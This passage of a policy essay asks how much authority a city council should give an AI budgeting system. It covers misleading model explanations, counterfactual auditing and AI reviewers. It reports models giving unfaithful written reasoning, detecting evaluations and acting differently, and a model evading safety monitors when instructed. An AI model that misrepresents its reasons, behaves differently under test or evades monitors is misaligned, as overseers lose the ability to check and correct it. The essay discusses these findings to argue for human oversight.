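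For the larger commercial models, the misleading share was about 7%. If that rate held for a budget system, about four of a year's 52 weekly explanations would mislead the council, or more than 600 of 8,760 hourly ones. The councillors could not identify the misleading ones by reading them. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its written reasoning was 96% as similar as when it gave the same answer twice. This measure overstates the likeness because two arguments about the same facts will share many words, but it suggests that the text may reveal little about what decided the answer.

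Committee members also invent reasons for what they have done. But the council can rerun a software decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a rate-setter. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to explain odd behaviour in language models. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two of the code's variables, with no other change, reduced this to one in 30. A full investigation cost one or two dollars. In the paper's tests, none of three tools that read a model's internal activity helped another model predict the effect of such changes.

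An auditor could rerun the decision that cut a district's buses with a different average income or share of elderly residents, and see whether the system still made the cut. This would be better evidence than the published reasons, and the auditor would not need to follow the system's reasoning. The council would have to keep a copy of each software version and its data. However, models can notice tests. Exame reports that in one OpenAI test, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 84% of attempts, against 5 to 24% in a sample of real use. An auditor should therefore make the altered cases look like ordinary weekly data.

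A second AI system could check all 8,760 decisions, but the evidence so far is discouraging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had one OpenAI model review records in which another had broken rules in a simulation. Exame reports that the reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, and other studies have found that reading the reasoning helps. The reviewer may have missed violations because models from the same family share blind spots, which would repeat Rost's problem of checks that fail together. A city that used an AI reviewer should at least buy it from a different company.

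Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor but is harder to monitor, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when instructed to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect the trend to continue as models grow more capable, although they measured it only indirectly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the lawyer Winter concludes that developers should not sacrifice scrutiny for capability. A city has an easier choice than a developer, because moving money among three services doesn't require the most capable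 model. A simple statistical formula might do nearly as well, and the analyst could recalculate every step.

### Advice, a band or full authority

The council could give the system one of three levels of power, which differ in what happens if nobody acts. If the system only advises, no money moves until a committee votes. If it acts within limits the council has set, money moves unless somebody stops it. If it holds delegated authority, money moves and councillors can stop it only through a special procedure, as the government would need to do to override the Bank of England on interest rates.

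*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that AI tools that summarize what a population wants may inform collective decisions but should not bind them, and that even a very good one should not replace voting. Voters can see how an election counts each person equally, but they cannot check how a language model weighed what each of them wrote. A model also has no settled character that would commit it to what it has said, and it can produce a plausible reason for anything. Finally, citizens give officials authority on conditions, and those conditions lapse if nobody feels qualified to resist a judgement that everyone calls superior.

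Some of this applies less to a budget system. A survey average with published weights is easy to recalculate, so residents could check that it counted their answers equally. The point about plausible reasons applies in full, as does the worry about deference. Deference also undermines the advisory arrangement, since staff at the Department for Work and Pensions were formally free to disagree with the fraud algorithm. A committee that voted on a package every week would probably end up approving whatever the system proposed, but monthly votes would give it time to refuse some packages. Members could write down their own preferences before seeing the proposal, as a monetary policy committee using AI would also need to do.

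The best argument for delegating more starts from the harm done by delay. If moving £1 million from buses to debt advice gains 600 WELLBYs a year, each month's delay loses 50, and the people who bear that loss are in debt now. The councillors who cause the delay may be no more transparent than the software, since they rarely record why one district got the money, they hear most from residents who complain, and nobody can rerun their decisions with one fact changed. If a system had beaten the council's own choices in fair trials for five years, a councillor who still insisted on voting would owe those residents an explanation. Rost accepts that this argument from results is the strongest one for AI authority. He replies that people need an independent way to judge the results, and that a vastly superior system might be the only one able to judge whether the measure still captured what people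 cared about. Debt advice and buses are a long way from that point, because an ordinary statistician can run the trial.

The argument justifies letting the system act within a band, but not giving it authority that councillors would struggle to take back. The gains come from acting quickly on good evidence, and the system can do that while councillors keep the power to stop it the same day. Within the band, it could handle changes that are small, urgent and easy to reverse, such as sending home visitors to streets where a cold spell has raised calls for help. Permanently moving money between services takes longer to prove right and is harder to undo, and a committee loses little by voting on it monthly or quarterly.

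The council could widen the band as the system built a good record. It might double the weekly limit after two years in which trial results matched the forecasts, and halve it after a serious miss. A good record would show that the system predicts well and keeps within its limits, but not that a point gained by an unhappy resident should count as 1.5 points, because the trials use that weight to score the results.
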